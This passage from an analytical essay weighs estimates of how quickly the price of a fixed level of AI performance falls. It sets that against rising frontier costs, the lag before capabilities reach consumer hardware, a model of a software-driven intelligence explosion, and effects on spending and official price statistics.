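| 5× | The cost of running GPQA Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | $2,000 | 4.3 years |
| 13× | The cost of reaching a given score (Roodman and Bye) | $296 | 2.7 years |
| 50× | The median token price trend (Epoch AI's 2025 study) | $20 | 1.8 years |

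A constant rate is a simplification, because the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly the longer that level has been available. If the logarithmic rate fell linearly from Roodman and Bye's initial 75× per year to their 4.7× after two years, and then stayed there, the job would still reach $50 in about 2.7 years, the same as at a constant 13×. The next tenfold drop, to $5, would then take a year and a half instead of 11 months. The average rate therefore works for the first few years after a capability appears but overstates how fast the price falls after that.

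### Why prices fall

Whether the decline lasts depends on what causes it. Gundlach and colleagues split it into better algorithms, better hardware and stronger competition.

They started with open-weight models because competition between hosts should keep the price of such a model close to the cost of running it, so a fall in that price should mostly reflect technical progress. Among the best-value open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by 4.6× per year. After removing the effect of better hardware, the decline is about 3× per year, which they attribute to algorithms. They attribute any extra decline among proprietary models to competition.

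The hardware step seems to contain an error. The source they cite reports that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so the price decline should be divided by 1.3. They multiplied it by 0.7 instead, which is the same as dividing by 1.43. This gives their published figure of 3.2× for algorithms on GPQA Diamond, while dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5×.

The table below uses 1.3×. The paper has no separate rate for closed models, so the table measures competition by comparing all best-value models with the open-weight ones.

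| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cost decline, all best-value models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Cost decline, open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Hardware | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Algorithms (open-weight decline ÷ hardware) | 3.5× | 3.6× |
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight) | 1.2× | 2.5× |

Algorithms are the largest estimated cause on both benchmarks, but competition matters much more on the mathematics test than on the other. The figure for algorithms is a remainder, so it includes everything the other two factors miss, such as better training data and distillation.

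The estimate is also uncertain. The published 90% interval for GPQA Diamond is 1.5× to 6.8×. Across all open-weight models, not just the best-value ones, cost fell by only 1.2× per year, which leaves no decline to attribute to algorithms after accounting for hardware.

Prices for open-weight models may also have fallen because of competition. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 27 companies that had hosted models on the marketplace OpenRouter by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. If the new companies forced hosts to accept lower profit margins, those lower margins caused some of the price decline attributed to algorithmic progress.

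Another part of the decline comes from developers spending more on training. A small model that is distilled or trained for longer can match a bigger one and costs less to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that reducing the computation needed to run a model by a factor of 10 takes roughly 10 to 100 times more computation in training. That trade is worthwhile for a model with many users, but training budgets limit how often developers can repeat it.

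These causes won't all last equally well. Competition can lower prices only to cost. Hardware improvement is steadier but slow. At 1.3× per year, Denain's $50,000 job would take 26 years to reach $50. A forecast of 5× or more per year therefore depends on continued progress in algorithms and training.

Denain points to shorter reasoning and a steady stream of ways to produce each token with less computation, but also expects a limit. Below some number of parameters, a model is probably too small to be a good general agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself), however well its developer distils it. Nobody knows where that limit is. Simple question answering could keep getting cheaper long after agent work stops getting cheaper, and a benchmark of exam questions wouldn't show the difference.

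### Whether a cheaper model can do the same work

Denain also notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, so a cheap model may match an expensive one on a test but fail on an unusual request.

Customers don't seem to treat models with equal benchmark scores as interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score on a combined index of eight benchmarks. Yet open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, down from 45% in August. Customers who pay more for closed models may know of differences that the benchmarks miss, or they may worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand. Either way, some model reaches a given score at a low price before most customers will accept it as a replacement for a more expensive one.

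### The best model keeps getting more expensive to run

The fixed-performance price also does not measure the cost of using the best available model. As a given score became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model of the day on a benchmark rose by 3× to 18× per year. Record-setting models tend to be larger and to reason for longer. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, setting the record costs ten times as much as before.

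If prices kept falling at the GPQA Diamond rate of 5.3× per year, a customer who spends $1 per task today would pay about 4 cents for the same score in two years. A customer who also starts at $1 but always switches to the best model would pay $9 per task by then if frontier cost rose by 3× per year, and $324 if it rose by 18×. The $324 figure is hard to take literally, because only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond and only five did on each of the other two benchmarks.

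Higher spending also explains part of the progress in scores. Gundlach and colleagues found that best-value models improved about half as fast on GPQA Diamond when cost was held constant as when it was ignored. The difference was smaller for mathematics and software repair.

### Are high inference costs a lasting burden?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks rising inference costs will hold back the use of AI. As Denain summarises the argument, developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Ord thinks this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for longer outputs to benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but every use adds a new inference cost.

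Ord also estimated that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. The estimate comes from two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on a mathematics exam. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so reinforcement learning would have to increase a hundredfold twice to match it. Denain finds this evidence weak, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and training methods have probably improved since.

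The argument about cost has more data behind it. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, compared agents with human software engineers. METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of such a task by its length to get an hourly rate, which he read off a METR chart:

- A human engineer costs about $120 an hour.
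- At their most economical task lengths, agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 (o3).
- Near the limit of their abilities they cost far more. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 costs $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

Ord is concerned that the hourly rate is rising as well as the bill per task, which would make the newest abilities less and less competitive with human labour. A rising bill per task would not be a problem by itself, since longer tasks are worth more. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and the highest rates are for OpenAI models whose prices METR had apparently estimated from those of the older o1.

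Denain replies that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out, so the comparison can't show how much the price of the same ability falls later. This is a strong reply for any fixed ability. The price of o3's level of performance would fall from $350 an hour to the human rate of $120 in about eight months at 5× per year, or five months at 13×. Ord accepts that costs fall if people wait.

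Ord is still right that the wait for new abilities to become affordable could get longer. Suppose the hourly cost of the newest abilities triples each year, while the cost of any given ability falls by 13× per year. Each year's new abilities would then take about five months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Ord's growing delay and Denain's rapid decline in cost could therefore both be real. A forecast of when AI will first do a job should use frontier cost, and a forecast of when the job will become cheap should also include the time it takes for that cost to fall.

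### From the frontier to a home computer

Some forecasts of how AI capabilities will spread don't need a price trend. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU. The copy of its analysis in the Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for a card costing under $2,500. Epoch AI concluded that new capabilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, which makes regulation harder.

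To forecast when a capability will escape providers' control, the time it takes to reach models that run on a personal computer is more useful than an annual price reduction factor. A provider can refuse customers or monitor what they do, however little it charges, but it can't do either when people run a model on their own computers. This lag is measured on benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. The models in this comparison also have at most about 40 billion parameters. If there is a minimum size for capable agents, the lag for agent work could grow even while the lag on exam questions stays short.

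### The speed of AI research

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, uses a rate of price decline to study whether AI could speed up its own development. The question is whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which Tadepalli calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. In the model this takes two things. AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task quickly enough, and it has to become efficient enough at the tasks it already does. The second condition is a ratio:

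efficiency returns = growth rate of AI efficiency / growth rate of research staff

An explosion requires the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth to exceed 1. Tadepalli sets staff growth at 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4×. For efficiency, Tadepalli gives half the weight to the 3.2× per year (1.17 log points) that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to algorithms, and divides the other half equally among three estimates of progress in training, at 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 log points. The weighted average is 0.92 log points, or 2.5× per year, so the ratio is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above 1.

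Leaving out hardware and profit margins is right for this question because, with a fixed stock of chips, neither better chips nor price cuts add automated researchers. Putting Epoch AI's 2025 median of 50× into the formula would give a ratio of about 4.5, and the efficiency condition would look easily met.

Correcting the hardware step raises the ratio from 1.07 to about 1.12, a small change relative to its 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. That share depends heavily on the efficiency rate. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the efficiency rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

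The 3.2× estimate is a weak basis for forecasting how fast AI could advance research. It comes from 35 price observations on a science exam, which may be a poor guide to how efficiently AI does research. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow progress even if AI labour became abundant.

### Total spending and economic statistics

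If AI gets cheaper, total spending on it rises only if demand grows by a larger factor than the price falls, a possibility economists call the Jevons paradox. To estimate how strongly demand responds to price, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. When a host's price was 1% lower, customers bought about 1.1% more tokens from it. Much of that increase must come from customers switching hosts, so the whole market responds less. They concluded that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

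That result can't be combined with a long price trend. Demirer and colleagues also found that the lowest price of a GPT-4-level model had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years, or 32× per year. Over a fall that large, spending would double if each 1% price cut raised demand by 1.1%, but halve if it raised demand by 0.9%. Their estimate for individual hosts has a standard error of 0.22, so it is compatible with both outcomes. It also relies on differences between hosts from one day to the next, which are weak evidence of what companies do when they have years to adapt.

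The average price paid is more useful for forecasting revenue than the price of a fixed level of performance. On OpenRouter, the average stayed fairly steady during 2025, at around $1 per million input tokens, because customers used the savings to move to better models. A forecaster who multiplied expected token use by a fixed-performance price would have badly underestimated spending.

Official statistics need another kind of price. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary conference draft, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose an index of AI prices for the national accounts. They divide the launch price of each leading model from March 2023 to March 2026 by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The resulting price falls by 38.5% a year, a factor of about 1.6.

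This is far below Epoch AI's rates because it follows the price of new leading models instead of the price of a fixed level of performance. The authors left DeepSeek's R1 out of the trend because its very low price reflected a new competitor's strategy, but models like that set the price records in a fixed-performance series.

Dividing by the score is also questionable, because the scale has no natural zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so GPT-5 counts as about 15% better. If Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the two models would score about 30 and 50, GPT-5 would count as about 67% better, and the measured price would fall faster without any change in the models. The 1.6× figure is therefore a poor guide to either the cost of a given task or how much official statistics should be corrected.

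Companies often have to redesign their work and train staff before they benefit from AI, so Bontadini and colleagues expect adoption to lag behind the fall in price. Even if the price of a job falls from $500 to $50, it may still go undone if the company hasn't reorganised around it.

Price matters to heavy users. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. The average price that American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, an unusually large cut for an existing model, and some companies were steering employees towards cheaper models. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September.

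The 41% drop reflects both price cuts and these changes in what customers buy. Suppose frontier tokens cost $2 per million and all others 20 cents. The change in share alone would then lower the average price from $1.15 to $1.01. Extending the 41% drop to a full year gives a price decline of nearly 3× per year, but that would be a bad forecast because the series starts at a peak and companies can only switch to cheaper models once.

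The data on spending are mixed. The top 1% of Ramp's customers cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, while OpenAI reported that its revenue from businesses grew 32% from June to July. The cut fits the view that cheaper tokens don't raise spending in the short run, but a month or two of data is too little to show what happens over several years.
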